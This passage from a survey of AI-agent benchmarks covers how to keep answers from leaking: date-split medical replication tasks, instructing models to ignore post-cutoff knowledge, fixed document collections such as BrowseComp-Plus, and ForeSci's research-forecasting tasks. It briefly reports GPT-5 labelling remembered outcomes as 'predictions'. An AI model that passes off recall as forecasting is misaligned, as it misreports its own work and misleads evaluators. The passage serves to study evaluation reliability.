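The 25 papers all appeared on or after 1 July 2026, and the latest stated knowledge cutoff among the eight tested models is June 2026, for Claude Opus 5.5. For that model, the gap between the cutoff and the first paper may be as short as a day. For the others, it ranges from about six weeks for GPT-6 Luna to nine months for Qwen3.8 27B. These cutoffs are all the developers' own statements, but when Qian and colleagues measured where models' knowledge of dated economic facts ended, they found that it was generally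 no later than the stated cutoff. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the same quarter as its stated cutoff, and Llama-3.3-70B's ended ten quarters before. Their method locates the point where most knowledge ends, so it could miss a model's knowledge of a few later papers.

GPT-6 Luna also wrote the neutral questions, each in two sentences. The first names the population, the dataset and its version, the exposure, the outcome and the main adjustments. The second asks for exactly one quantity in a stated format. The instructions forbid the paper's title, any number from the results, and words that reveal the direction of the results, such as "protective" or "risk factor". A question for the magnesium study might ask how blood magnesium relates to depressive symptoms among adults in the 2021 to 2023 NHANES survey, and request an odds ratio with its confidence interval. In the later review, GPT-6 Sol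 looked for subtler hints, such as calling an exposure a "deficiency".

### Telling a model to forget

Three months of medical publishing yielded only 25 tasks, and these will expire once models' training cutoffs pass September 2026. Decades of older studies would also be usable if models could reliably ignore what they learned after a given date. Li and colleagues rejected this approach because telling models to do this had failed in earlier experiments.

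*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports a test in which researchers told three models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. A model succeeded if its answer changed to fit that date. The models succeeded about 82.5% of the time on plain facts, such as who was president, and 70% of the time on words whose meaning had changed. On questions that a later event affects only indirectly, they succeeded 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told to act as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020. If it answers 2021, it has used information about the pandemic, even though the question doesn't mention one. Predictions are especially vulnerable to this problem because later knowledge can affect a prediction without appearing in it.

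Models that reason at length before answering did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them and OpenAI's o3 on about half. Better prompts also help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. With the best combination of these steps, three models chose the correct answer for the earlier date on 59% to 71% of the indirect questions. The rates depend heavily on which questions are used. With the same basic instruction and measure of success, GPT-4o scored 14% in the first study and 57% in the second, which used only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

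Even a much higher success rate would leave a deeper problem, which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, state formally. Let *θ* be the parameters of a model trained on everything up to today, and *θₜ* the parameters it would have had if training had stopped at date *t*. An evaluator wants one forecast but observes another:

wanted forecast = f(question; θₜ)

observed forecast = f(question + instruction to ignore later events; θ)

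The model with parameters *θₜ* does not exist, so there is nothing to compare the observed forecast with. A correct forecast may come from good reasoning or from remembering the outcome, and a wrong one may be a real mistake or an imitation of a less informed forecaster. A fall in accuracy after the instruction therefore cannot show that the instruction worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the same problem arises when a developer trains a model to forget, unless someone can inspect what the training removed.

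Implausibly high accuracy can show that an instruction to ignore later information failed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time up to 2010 and 98.0% afterwards. For quarters after its real knowledge cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were only about five of these. When the instruction appeared in the user's message and not only in the system prompt, the model declined to answer for most of the later quarters.

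In a test with more data, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing later than the previous day and asked for each day's S&P 500 level. Its average error was only 0.8%, but anyone who knows the previous day's level can come about that close, so the direction of the daily change is more informative. GPT-4o got the direction right 69.6% of the time for days before its real training cutoff, which is far better than forecasting without hindsight could achieve, and 42.2% of the time for days after it.

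GPT-5, a newer model, behaved the same way when Qian and colleagues told it to assume a past date. It labelled some answers about its training period as predictions, and 82% of those were correct, compared with 39% of its answers about later dates. An evaluator who trusted the labels would have counted remembered results as successful predictions.

### What the agents can read

Li and colleagues let the agents use the scientific literature because an analyst needs it to look up variable definitions and the conventions of earlier studies. The agents can search PubMed and three other indexes of papers, a store of genetic data, a register of clinical trials, the research archive Zenodo, and the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages. General web search is off. The agents' command line can connect only to hosts on an allowlist, such as the government servers that distribute NHANES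 and sites that provide software packages. The paper's findings are kept in a separate location that the agents cannot access.

The search tools include the cutoff date in every query, then check the date of each record that comes back. The second check is necessary because databases often record an incomplete date as 1 January. If a paper from August 2026 has only the year in its record, it would be dated 1 January 2026 and appear to predate a cutoff in June. Checking the same field again would not reveal the error, so catching it requires a fuller date from another source.

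The tools also remove links from older papers to the newer papers that cite them, since the study under test could be one of them. A blocklist for each task, modelled on PaperBench's, covers that study's identifiers and its URLs on the publisher's site. After each run, an audit uses two of the indexes to look up every paper that the agent encountered or cited from memory, and flags any that first appeared after the cutoff.

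The agents' 17,429 tool calls returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff, so the date filter evidently worked. Dates on papers are also more reliable than dates on the open web, because publishers rarely rewrite a paper after it appears.

But counting dates cannot reveal an answer in a document with an acceptable date. Some sources change over time, as researchers add results to trial registrations and upload new versions of archived files. An older paper may also have reported nearly the same finding from an earlier round of the same survey. The count also covers only records that the search tools returned, not files that the agent downloaded from the allowed hosts. A government server that distributes survey data may also hold a report with the percentage that the task requires. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some accessible sources may contain answers. Having someone read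 a sample of the records, as Jung and colleagues did for their filter, would give a better idea of how many do.

### Running each task without data

Each model also attempted every task with no data or tools. It saw the same question and form, but had to predict every value from what it already knew. This no-data control measures how many tasks a model can pass without doing any analysis. Models attempted each task three times in each condition, and a run that timed out or produced no answer counted as a failure. The table gives the average pass rates and the gains calculated from them.

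| Model | Without data | With data and tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.7 points |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 points |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 points |
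| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 points |

GPT-6 Astra scored 94.7% with access to data, but in the control it could pass half of the tasks without opening a file. Access to data still raised every model's score by a large margin. Models with data rarely abandoned a correct guess, and they corrected between 69% and 84% of the individual claims they had got wrong without it.

But the gain is a poor way to rank models. GPT-6 Astra gained less than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash because it had fewer tasks left to gain. The top three models are also too close to rank, since each task is worth four percentage points. A model that passed 24 of 25 tasks could have a true pass rate from about 80% to 99%.

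The control accounts for whatever a model knew beforehand, whether it remembered the finding or inferred it, but not for answers that the agent found with its tools, which would count towards the gain. Because the agent receives the data and the literature together, the results also don't show how much each contributes. An agent might rely partly on reading earlier estimates and reporting something similar. A third condition, with literature search but no data, would show how well an agent could do from the literature alone.

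### Guessing the result of an unseen study

The screening of the 2,131 shortlisted papers shows that new medical findings are often easy to guess, which may help explain how a model could pass half of the tasks without data even though the studies appeared after its training. GPT-6 Sol saw only the neutral question for each paper. It predicted the direction of the result and whether it would be significant, gave a numerical estimate, and stated whether it recognised the finding.

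Among studies that had found a significant association, GPT-6 Sol matched both the direction and the significance 83% of the time. Its numerical guesses fell inside the paper's confidence interval 52% of the time. Its self-reports indicated no knowledge of the finding for 85% of the papers and uncertainty about the rest. Such self-reports are weak evidence, as Qian and colleagues' test of GPT-5 showed. But GPT-6 Sol did about equally well on papers from July, August and September. Leaked training data would probably have helped most with the July papers.

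GPT-6 Sol matched only 16% of the null findings (those of no significant association) and predicted a significant effect for 61% of them. For most of the rest, it presumably predicted a non-significant result but still named a direction, which did not count as a match. A model that had read the papers would have matched the null findings too, so the low score suggests that GPT-6 Sol was mostly guessing and tended to predict significant effects.

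That expectation is usually correct because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish significant results and leave null ones unpublished. Of the shortlisted papers with either a significant or a null finding, 94% reported a significant association. Someone who knew nothing about medicine could therefore predict significance every time and be right that often, but would still have to predict the direction of the association.

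Many new papers also closely resemble old ones. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, describe large numbers of NHANES papers that each relate a single factor to a single disease. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that shared their exposure and outcome with at least one other. Of these, 198 were from 2024, up from 12 in 2022. Those 198 were only about 4% of that year's NHANES papers, so exact repeats can't explain most of the successful guesses. Similar studies, such as those of the same disease with a slightly different measure of body fat, probably explain more.

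A guessable answer can be predicted from what people knew before the study, whereas a leaked one comes from the study itself. For example, a doctor could predict that smokers will have worse lungs in a new survey. A forecasting test is meant to measure how well an agent guesses, but in a test of data analysis, guessing lets an agent pass without analysing anything, just as a leak does. In their instructions to the review model, Li and colleagues blur this distinction by describing any item that a model passes without data as "leaked".

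Date limits and blocklists remove leaked answers but have no effect on guessable ones. To account for guessing, an evaluator can subtract the score a model gets without data, ask for precise numbers instead of directions, or choose findings that are hard to predict. Asking for precise numbers can make guessing much harder. For studies of reported drug side effects, GPT-6 Sol matched the direction and significance of 28 out of 29 significant findings, but only 30% of its numerical guesses fell inside the confidence interval.

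Li and colleagues relied mainly on choosing findings that are hard to predict. If GPT-6 Sol correctly guessed the direction and significance of a paper's finding, the paper could get no more than a "maybe" in the review. The instructions favoured null results, odd pairings of exposure and outcome, and specific numbers. A finding that GPT-6 Sol guessed could still be included, and it must have missed some that another model, or another attempt, would get right. This helps explain why models passed 24% to 51% of the tasks without data. They would probably have passed more on an unscreened set.

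Choosing tasks with unexpected answers and standard methods makes the test better at detecting whether an agent did the analysis, but less representative of medical research. A 95% pass rate on the 25 tasks therefore does not mean that an agent could repeat 95% of new medical studies.

Unexpected findings are also more likely to be false. Suppose researchers test 100 unlikely associations, of which 10 are real, and detect 80% of the real ones. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, they get 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of their significant results are wrong. If 50 of the 100 associations had been real, they would have 40 true findings and 2.5 false ones, and only about 6% would be wrong. The review reduced this risk by preferring large samples and strong statistical evidence. But if a false finding got through, an agent that analysed the data well could fail for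 disagreeing with it.

### Agreement with the paper

The score measures whether the agent agrees with the paper, as Li and colleagues note. A task about hospital costs shows how agreement can differ from sound analysis. Dey (2026), in *Who measures the measurers*, used the cost reports that US hospitals file with the government to calculate the share of their spending that goes to administration. The median was 17.9% for 2,142 non-profit hospitals in the 2023 fiscal year.

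GLM 5.3 answered 20.42% and failed. It had used the cost reports' column for total costs before reclassification, a step in which hospitals move costs between categories. Dey had used net costs. The agent's written report also gave the figure for net costs, 17.40%, but only as a check on its main result. Li and colleagues say this figure matches the paper. So the agent had run an analysis very close to Dey's, but failed because it entered a different number in the form.

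Choosing the other column is not obviously a mistake. Dey's methods section mentions the net column, but the agent could not read that section, and an accountant with the same question might have chosen either column. Li and colleagues attribute some failures to choices that a paper leaves implicit, and a short neutral question can also leave out choices that the paper states. Such choices can matter a great deal, as they did in Gao and Xiao's finance study.

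The tolerance in this case is unclear as well. Dey gives no confidence interval for the median, only the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of hospitals, 12.4% to 25.1%. The scorer cannot have used that range, because the failed answer of 20.42% lies well inside it. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about 17.6% to 18.2%, and the 17.40% that Li and colleagues accept as a match would narrowly fail too.

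A confidence interval is an odd tolerance because it describes how much an estimate might vary in a new sample, while the agent uses the same data as the paper. An exact repeat of the analysis would give the same number, so any difference comes from the analysts' choices. An agent can therefore pass despite large differences in method if the study is small and its interval is wide, but may fail over a trivial difference if the study is very large. Li and colleagues call the interval an operational tolerance, which is fair because any alternative would also need an arbitrary limit.

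Other failures had nothing to do with the analysis. On the magnesium question, GLM 5.3 calculated an odds ratio of 0.922, with an interval of 0.828 to 1.025, almost exactly the paper's 0.92 (0.83 to 1.03). Its report correctly concluded that there was no significant association. It failed because it entered the direction as negative in the form, as the estimate was slightly below 1. In a task on deaths after medical procedures, GPT-6 Luna could not obtain the data and declined to invent an answer. This also counted as a failure, though declining is much better than reporting a plausible guess.

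Undeserved passes are harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to inspect a pass. An agent can make two mistakes that cancel out, use a poor method that happens to give the right direction, or repeat a mistake that the paper made. Suchak and colleagues warn that formulaic NHANES studies often fail to correct for the number of associations tested, which produces false discoveries. An agent that follows the same formula will reproduce them and pass. This problem is much smaller for five of the eight NHANES tasks, which require figures such as how common a condition is. The other three involve an association, and a reader would need to examine the agent's code and the paper's methods to know whether a pass reflects good analysis.

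## BrowseComp-Plus: a fixed document collection in place of the web

Date limits, blocklists and content filters usually leave agents searching live sources, so two runs of the same test can return different pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a stored collection of 100,195 documents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, whose answers agents have sometimes found online. Chen and colleagues released the benchmark in August 2025 and presented it at a major language-technology conference in July 2026.

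### Building the collection

BrowseComp provides a short answer to each of its 1,266 questions but not the pages that support it. Chen and colleagues therefore gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it split the question into clues, search the web, and cite a page as evidence for each clue. o3 failed to do this for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download every page that o3 had cited, sometimes because the address did not exist.

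Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the evidence together was enough to answer the question. When it was not, they searched the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed. When the students checked samples of one another's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

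The students also marked which documents contain the final answer, including those that give it only implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many papers a researcher has published, a document that lists them all qualifies even if it doesn't state the total. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, and 2.9 of them contain the answer.

Most pages in the collection are distractors. To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then stored up to 100 Google results for each query. For a question about a school that held its graduation in 2003, the distractors might include pages about other schools' graduations that year.

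The checks removed a third of BrowseComp's questions, probably not at random. They kept a question only if o3 or a student, who already knew the answer, could find evidence for every part of it. The questions that are hardest to document are therefore missing, so scores on BrowseComp-Plus and BrowseComp are not directly comparable.

### Separating the model from its search tool

A live-web test usually shows only whether the final answer is right. With a stored collection, an evaluator can also count how many of the evidence documents the agent retrieved and can change the model or the search tool while keeping everything else the same.

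In the 2025 tests, several models searched with BM25, the standard keyword formula. Search-R1, an open model trained to use search, answered 3.86% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 55.90% correctly. They searched the same documents with the same tool, so the gap comes almost entirely from the models. GPT-5 averaged 23 searches per question, while Search-R1 averaged fewer than two.

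GPT-5 then took the test with a better search tool, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which represents each text as a list of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. It can therefore find documents that express the same idea in different words. With this tool, GPT-5 retrieved 79% of the evidence documents instead of 62%, its accuracy rose to 70.12%, and it made slightly fewer searches (21.7 instead of 23.2).

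Chen and colleagues also gave some models the evidence documents directly. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 35.42% when it had to search with the better tool. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.25% and 10.36%. Most failures therefore came from not finding the evidence. This comparison isn't possible on the original BrowseComp, which does not record the supporting pages.

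### Scores since 2025

Scores have risen sharply since then, partly because of better search software. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, went back to BM25 and changed its settings. For each search term, BM25 adds the following to a document's score:

rarity of the term × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here *f* is the number of times the term appears, *L* is the document's length divided by the average length, and *k*₁ and *b* are settings. When *k*₁ is 0.9, a common choice, ten mentions of a term in a document of average length count only 1.7 times as much as one. Hsu and colleagues set *k*₁ to 25, which makes ten mentions count 7.4 times as much. The higher value suits BrowseComp-Plus, where documents average more than 5,000 words and can mention a term once in passing.

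Their agent could also look through up to 1,000 results per search and open documents in full, whereas the 2025 tool showed only the start of each of the top five. With these changes, GPT-5 scored 74.6% with BM25, slightly more than it had scored with the embedding model.

*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 in three harnesses, the software that runs a model's searches and controls how much of each document the model sees. The paper's own harness, also called CORE, finds relevant passages and returns only the best snippet from each, and the agent can request the surrounding text.

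| Model | Search software | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | BM25 | 3.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Tuned BM25 | 74.6% | Hsu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Tuned BM25 | 73.3% | Hsu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Tuned BM25 | 83.1% | Hsu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% | Vuong and colleagues |
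| GPT-5.4 | OpenResearcher | 91.4% | Vuong and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE | 94.9% | Vuong and colleagues |

GPT-5.4's scores range from 73.3% to 94.9% on the same questions and documents, so a score on a fixed collection reflects the search software as well as the model. Time limits may also affect scores, since Hsu and colleagues allowed only five minutes per question.

Scores also vary with the language model that judges the answers. The three groups in the table each used a different judge. When Hsu and colleagues had their judge rescore four of the 2025 runs, the scores rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points, although the answers were identical. The notes to the BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard mention concerns that the original judge, GPT-4.1, may not stay available. The official protocol described in *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B, an open model that evaluators can store alongside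 the documents.

With CORE, GPT-5.4 missed only about 42 questions, which leaves newer models little room to do better. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives BrowseComp-Plus scores for models of up to 36 billion parameters and original BrowseComp scores for larger ones. The larger models' scores are not strictly comparable because the models used different harnesses.

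### Guaranteed evidence in a small haystack

The BrowseComp-Plus collection contains the evidence for every question, so an agent never has to recognise that an answer cannot be found. The collection is also small enough that, if few questions share evidence, about one document in 20 supports the answer to some question, and a page on an obscure subject is quite likely to have been included because of one of the questions.

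Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding about 9.7 million educational web pages, which made the collection about 98 times larger (the paper gives the figure as ten). They concluded that the ranking of models and search tools would not change. But they tested only Search-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which both average fewer than two searches per question. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the embedding model fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while its accuracy with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. The embedding model's lead therefore shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7.

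Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, moved the questions to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. They could verify the evidence for only 80 of the 830 questions, and they edited 43 of those. They searched for evidence with BM25, so they probably missed some. Even so, a large collection not built around the questions evidently lacks much of the evidence needed to answer them.

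Evidence for the remaining questions is guaranteed, but it is much harder to find because only about one document in four million supports a given question, compared with one in 16,000 in BrowseComp-Plus. On an earlier set of 57 questions over ClimbMix, GPT-5.4 scored 68.4% with CORE, down from 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus. CORE's lead over OpenResearcher grew from 3.5 points to 12.3, though a 12.3-point lead on 57 questions is only seven answers. Some of the drop in score could reflect which questions survived, but it is large enough that a near-perfect score on the small collection is not evidence of near-perfect search on the web.

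### Misleading pages in DR3-Eval

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR3-Eval*, tried to keep more of the web's noise in a fixed collection. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, each with its own collection, and the agent has to write a report. They built the tasks in reverse, starting with documents and ending with a question:

1. Volunteers, mostly students, supplied sets of related files from real use, such as PDFs, spreadsheets and videos.
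2. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the files and proposed search terms. It labelled some as leading towards a solution and others as related but unhelpful.
3. The researchers collected up to 100 web pages for each term. From the pages for helpful terms, they separated those with the necessary evidence from those that were outdated, one-sided or inaccurate.
4. They wrote a question that requires both the volunteer's files and the pages with evidence.

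Because the question comes last, Xie and colleagues know that it can be answered from the collection, and they know which documents a good report has to use. Of 280 candidate tasks, they rejected 105 that had several plausible interpretations or no unique solution, and 75 that were too easy.

Each collection comes in five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The evidence pages stay the same while the number of misleading and irrelevant pages grows. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the eight models, cited 64.7% of the required documents at 64,000 tokens but 48.5% at 512,000. These are older models, and newer ones may handle large collections better. In a smaller experiment on 20 tasks, removing the misleading pages improved every model's results. When the researchers removed the evidence pages instead, agents did about as well as with no collection, so the other pages did not reveal the answers.

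DR3-Eval reproduces some of the web's unreliability but not its size, since even its largest collections average only 466 pages. To test whether this matters, Xie and colleagues had two models repeat some of the English tasks on the live web. Overall scores barely changed, from 48.3 to 48.0 for Qwen3-235B and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that the collection is a reliable substitute for web search.

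Some results changed more than the averages, however. Qwen cited 28.0% of the required documents when it searched the web, compared with 36.3% when it searched the collection, but its web reports covered more of the collection's key findings (38.5%, compared with 33.2%). It may have found the same facts on other pages. Similar averages for two models are weak evidence that the collection can substitute for the web, especially for stronger agents that search more widely.

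### What agents already know

A fixed collection does not prevent memory leakage. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 42 of Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' 80 questions (52.5%) with no tools, and 68 (85.0%) with search. With search, it must therefore have answered at least 26 of the 38 questions it had missed without tools. Search evidently helped a great deal, but readers could not tell from the 85.0% alone that the model could answer about half of the questions without it. Smaller models can answer far fewer questions from memory. Tongyi DeepResearch's 30-billion-parameter model answered 4.6% of BrowseComp-Plus with no tools.

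*LiveBrowseComp* used the stored documents to study how agents combine search with what they already know. It reports that agents solved up to 44.5% of questions without tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. A single attempt would usually score lower.

The researchers removed all the evidence documents from BrowseComp-Plus and left the distracting pages. Agents could still search, but the remaining pages were not meant to support the right answer. By the same four-attempt measure, six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with this search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The study concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that they give up correct guesses when they find no support.

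Dropping a guess is sometimes reasonable, though, because a careful researcher should become less confident in a hunch after finding nothing to support it and several pages that point to other answers. The low scores also suggest that few of the remaining documents reveal answers.

The agents' search records are more direct evidence of confirmation. The researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. The share of queries that came from the model's own guesses rose above 60% later in the search. When an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. But a guess can come from reasoning about the clues as well as from memory, so these figures alone do not measure memory leakage.

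### Questions that depend on recent facts

The second half of the study introduces 335 new questions that models should not be able to answer from memory. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. The researchers took events from six public databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They excluded widely reported events and answers that might still change. People wrote the questions, and three other people tried to solve each one. The researchers dropped any question that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes.

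Only one clue has to be recent, so the answer can be old. In one question, the recent clue is a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026, but the answer is 2020, the year of a similar vulnerability in another program.

With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on these questions, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. The study's results table shows drops of 14 to 36 points across 11 models, although its abstract gives a range of 25 to 40.

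The new questions do not seem to be harder for people. Testers who had not helped write them solved 31%, compared with 30% on BrowseComp, and took about as long. This supports the view that agents did worse because they could no longer rely on memory. But obscure new pages may also be harder to reach with an agent's search tool than with an ordinary browser. And if memory were the whole explanation, the models that had answered the most questions without tools should have lost the most points. GLM 5.1 had answered only about half as many without tools as MiniMax M2.5, yet it lost 34 points and MiniMax M2.5 lost 32.

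The study also claims that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. It cites a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new test, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and a Chinese version. But 0.74 is still fairly strong, and with 11 models the difference could be due to chance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such questions in *EvoBrowseComp*, using facts that emerged after 1 January 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without. People checked 400 of the 800 questions, and 87.8% of those passed every check of accuracy and clarity, so flawed questions may explain some of the failures.

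Like BioStudyBench's tasks, these questions will stop being held out as developers train models on newer data. Both benchmarks also use the live web and are available on Hugging Face, so an agent could find the dataset during the test. An evaluator needs recent questions and a stored document collection to guard against both kinds of leakage. Checking the evidence by hand for each new set of questions would take a lot of work, which is one reason to divide a single collection by date and reuse it for many questions.

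## ForeSci and FutureSim: one corpus divided by date

A large collection of dated documents can supply both the material an agent reads and the answers it is tested against. The evaluator chooses a date, lets the agent read everything up to it, and takes the reference answers from later documents. The held-out result is what researchers went on to study, or what happened next in the news. The evaluator doesn't have to list or filter the pages that contain the answer, because the agent's part of the collection ends before the answer existed. When newer models have learned the old answers, the evaluator can add recent documents and move the date forward.

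### How ForeSci gets its answers

In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can judge where AI research is heading. They collected papers up to March 2026 in four fast-moving areas: language-model agents, fine-tuning, retrieval, and image and video generation. Most tasks have a search cutoff of 30 September 2025 and ask about the next six months. The rest either have a cutoff of 31 December 2025 and ask about the next three months, or follow a conference's deadlines. The agents search a stored collection of 6,580 papers but can see only those from before the task's cutoff.

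There are 500 tasks, 125 for each of four kinds of decision:

- **Direction:** predict which line of research will gain momentum, and whether work on it will accelerate, hold steady, fragment or cool.
- **Bottleneck:** identify the main obstacle in an area and what would become possible without it.
- **Planning:** rank a fixed set of projects for a team that has to choose what to do next.
- **Venue:** choose the most suitable type of conference for a described project, and say what evidence the project still needs.

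To write the tasks, Tian and colleagues first sort the earlier papers into a tree of topics. For each topic, they record recurring limitations and changes in methods. They then make similar records from the later papers to identify what changed next. A language model drafts the question, the options and the reference answer from these records, and experts check the draft against the source papers. Three annotators examined samples of 50 links between topics and 50 recorded changes or limitations, and judged just over 90% of each to be accurate.

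The reference answer is therefore an interpretation of the later papers. Tian and colleagues do not say how much new work a direction needs to count as "accelerating". The venue answers are based even less on observed outcomes, since they rely partly on general profiles of what each conference expects.

The two sides are fairly simple to keep apart because the agents have no web access and the reference answers are in separate files that only the scorer opens. But the people and the model that wrote the questions had access to the later papers, so hindsight could have influenced the wording or the options. The experts checked every task for such hints. They also kept only tasks for which the later papers offered suitable evidence, which may favour topics that stayed active.

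Dividing the corpus by date does not stop a model from recalling later work from its training data. Tian and colleagues used only models with stated knowledge cutoffs before 30 September 2025, and searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for named papers, methods and datasets that first appeared after the task's cutoff. They found 117 possible cases, but on inspection all were the model's own proposals rather than references to existing work. This makes obvious leaks unlikely. However, a model could recommend a trend it half remembered without naming a paper, method or dataset, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured contamination of the training data.

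### One task from question to score

One task is to identify a promising research direction for agents that use software tools, over the six months from October 2025. GPT-5.2 attempted it inside ARIS, one of three agent systems in the study. The papers it could read included ones on a benchmark that checks whether agents call tools correctly, a security test, and a method for training agents to use tools. It predicted that work would accelerate on test suites that replay an agent's tool calls and check each step, arguing that these were a more immediate prospect than costly new training.

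The reference answer has six parts. They include standard tests for tool-using agents, assessment of the whole sequence of actions, realistic settings, and the label "accelerating". The agent's answer received four scores:

| Score | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual support | The answer's claims with claims drawn from the later papers | 1.000 |
| Agreement with later work | The answer's overall decision with the reference answer | 0.638 |
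| Traceability | The answer's main decisions with the earlier papers | 0.842 |
| Persuasiveness | The answer with what human reviewers tend to find convincing | 0.743 |

Factual support is an F1 score, as in SciConBench, for how well the answer's claims match the reference claims. A language model compares the claims, and partial matches get half credit. Despite its name, the score does not measure whether the answer describes the existing literature correctly. Here all five of the agent's claims matched, and together they covered all eight reference claims.

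Agreement with later work is calculated differently for each kind of task. For planning, it depends on whether the agent's first choice and the order of its ranking match the reference. For direction and bottleneck tasks, an embedding model measures how similar two pieces of text are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

agreement = average, over the parts of the reference answer, of the highest similarity to any claim in the agent's answer

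This formula gives an answer credit for being on the right subject, whatever it recommends. In another direction task, on efficient fine-tuning, GPT-5.2 predicted a standard form for evaluating such methods, while the reference answer was a new group of methods. Its factual support was 0, but its agreement score was 0.638, the same as in the tool-use task, where every claim was right. Average agreement on direction tasks ranged only from 0.581 to 0.637 across all the models and systems, so small differences in this score are weak evidence of foresight.

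### Plain models, retrieval and agents

Tian and colleagues ran four models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2, GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3) with no tools, with a single retrieval step, and inside three agent systems that search and reason over several steps. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from the published scores.

| System | Factual support | Agreement with later work | Traceability | Persuasiveness |
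|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.571 | 0.617 | – | 0.596 |
| Retrieval | 0.576 | 0.622 | 0.540 | 0.628 |
| Chain-of-Ideas agent | 0.594 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.650 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.595 | 0.642 | 0.578 | 0.645 |
| ARIS | 0.585 | 0.635 | 0.617 | 0.643 |

Retrieval hardly improved the two scores that depend on later papers, and the agents improved each by only about 0.02 over the models without tools. Almost half of the agents' gain in agreement came from GLM-4.6 on the planning tasks, where the average rose from 0.449 to 0.613. Reading the earlier papers may have helped little because the models had already learned much of that literature in training. El Lahib and colleagues similarly found that clean documents barely improved the Brier score in forecasting.

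The agents produced answers that were more persuasive and easier to trace to evidence, but they could still be far from the reference. In one planning task, a Qwen agent ranked five research directions for models that simulate visual scenes. It gave the lowest rank to tests of whether these models help robots and other physical agents, because the measures and tools were immature. The reference answer ranked the same work first, because the field lacked evidence that its models improved decisions. The agent's answer scored 0.892 for traceability and 0.200 for agreement.

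Tian and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by adding a check between gathering evidence and deciding. In a bottleneck task, for example, the check separates symptoms from underlying causes. On tasks they had not used to design the checks, factual support rose by 0.051 and agreement by 0.028. Support rose most on the bottleneck tasks, by 0.089, but on those tasks a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, both chose the main bottleneck and graded factual support. Some of the gain could come from that model's ability or from a bias towards its own choices.

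### Whether later research is the right answer

Researchers choose topics partly because of funding, fashion and the equipment they have, so a field can neglect a good idea for years. An agent loses points in ForeSci for proposing such an idea and gains them for correctly predicting a fad. In the planning example, a lack of good tools could be a reason to avoid the topic or to build the tools, and later papers can show only which option researchers chose.

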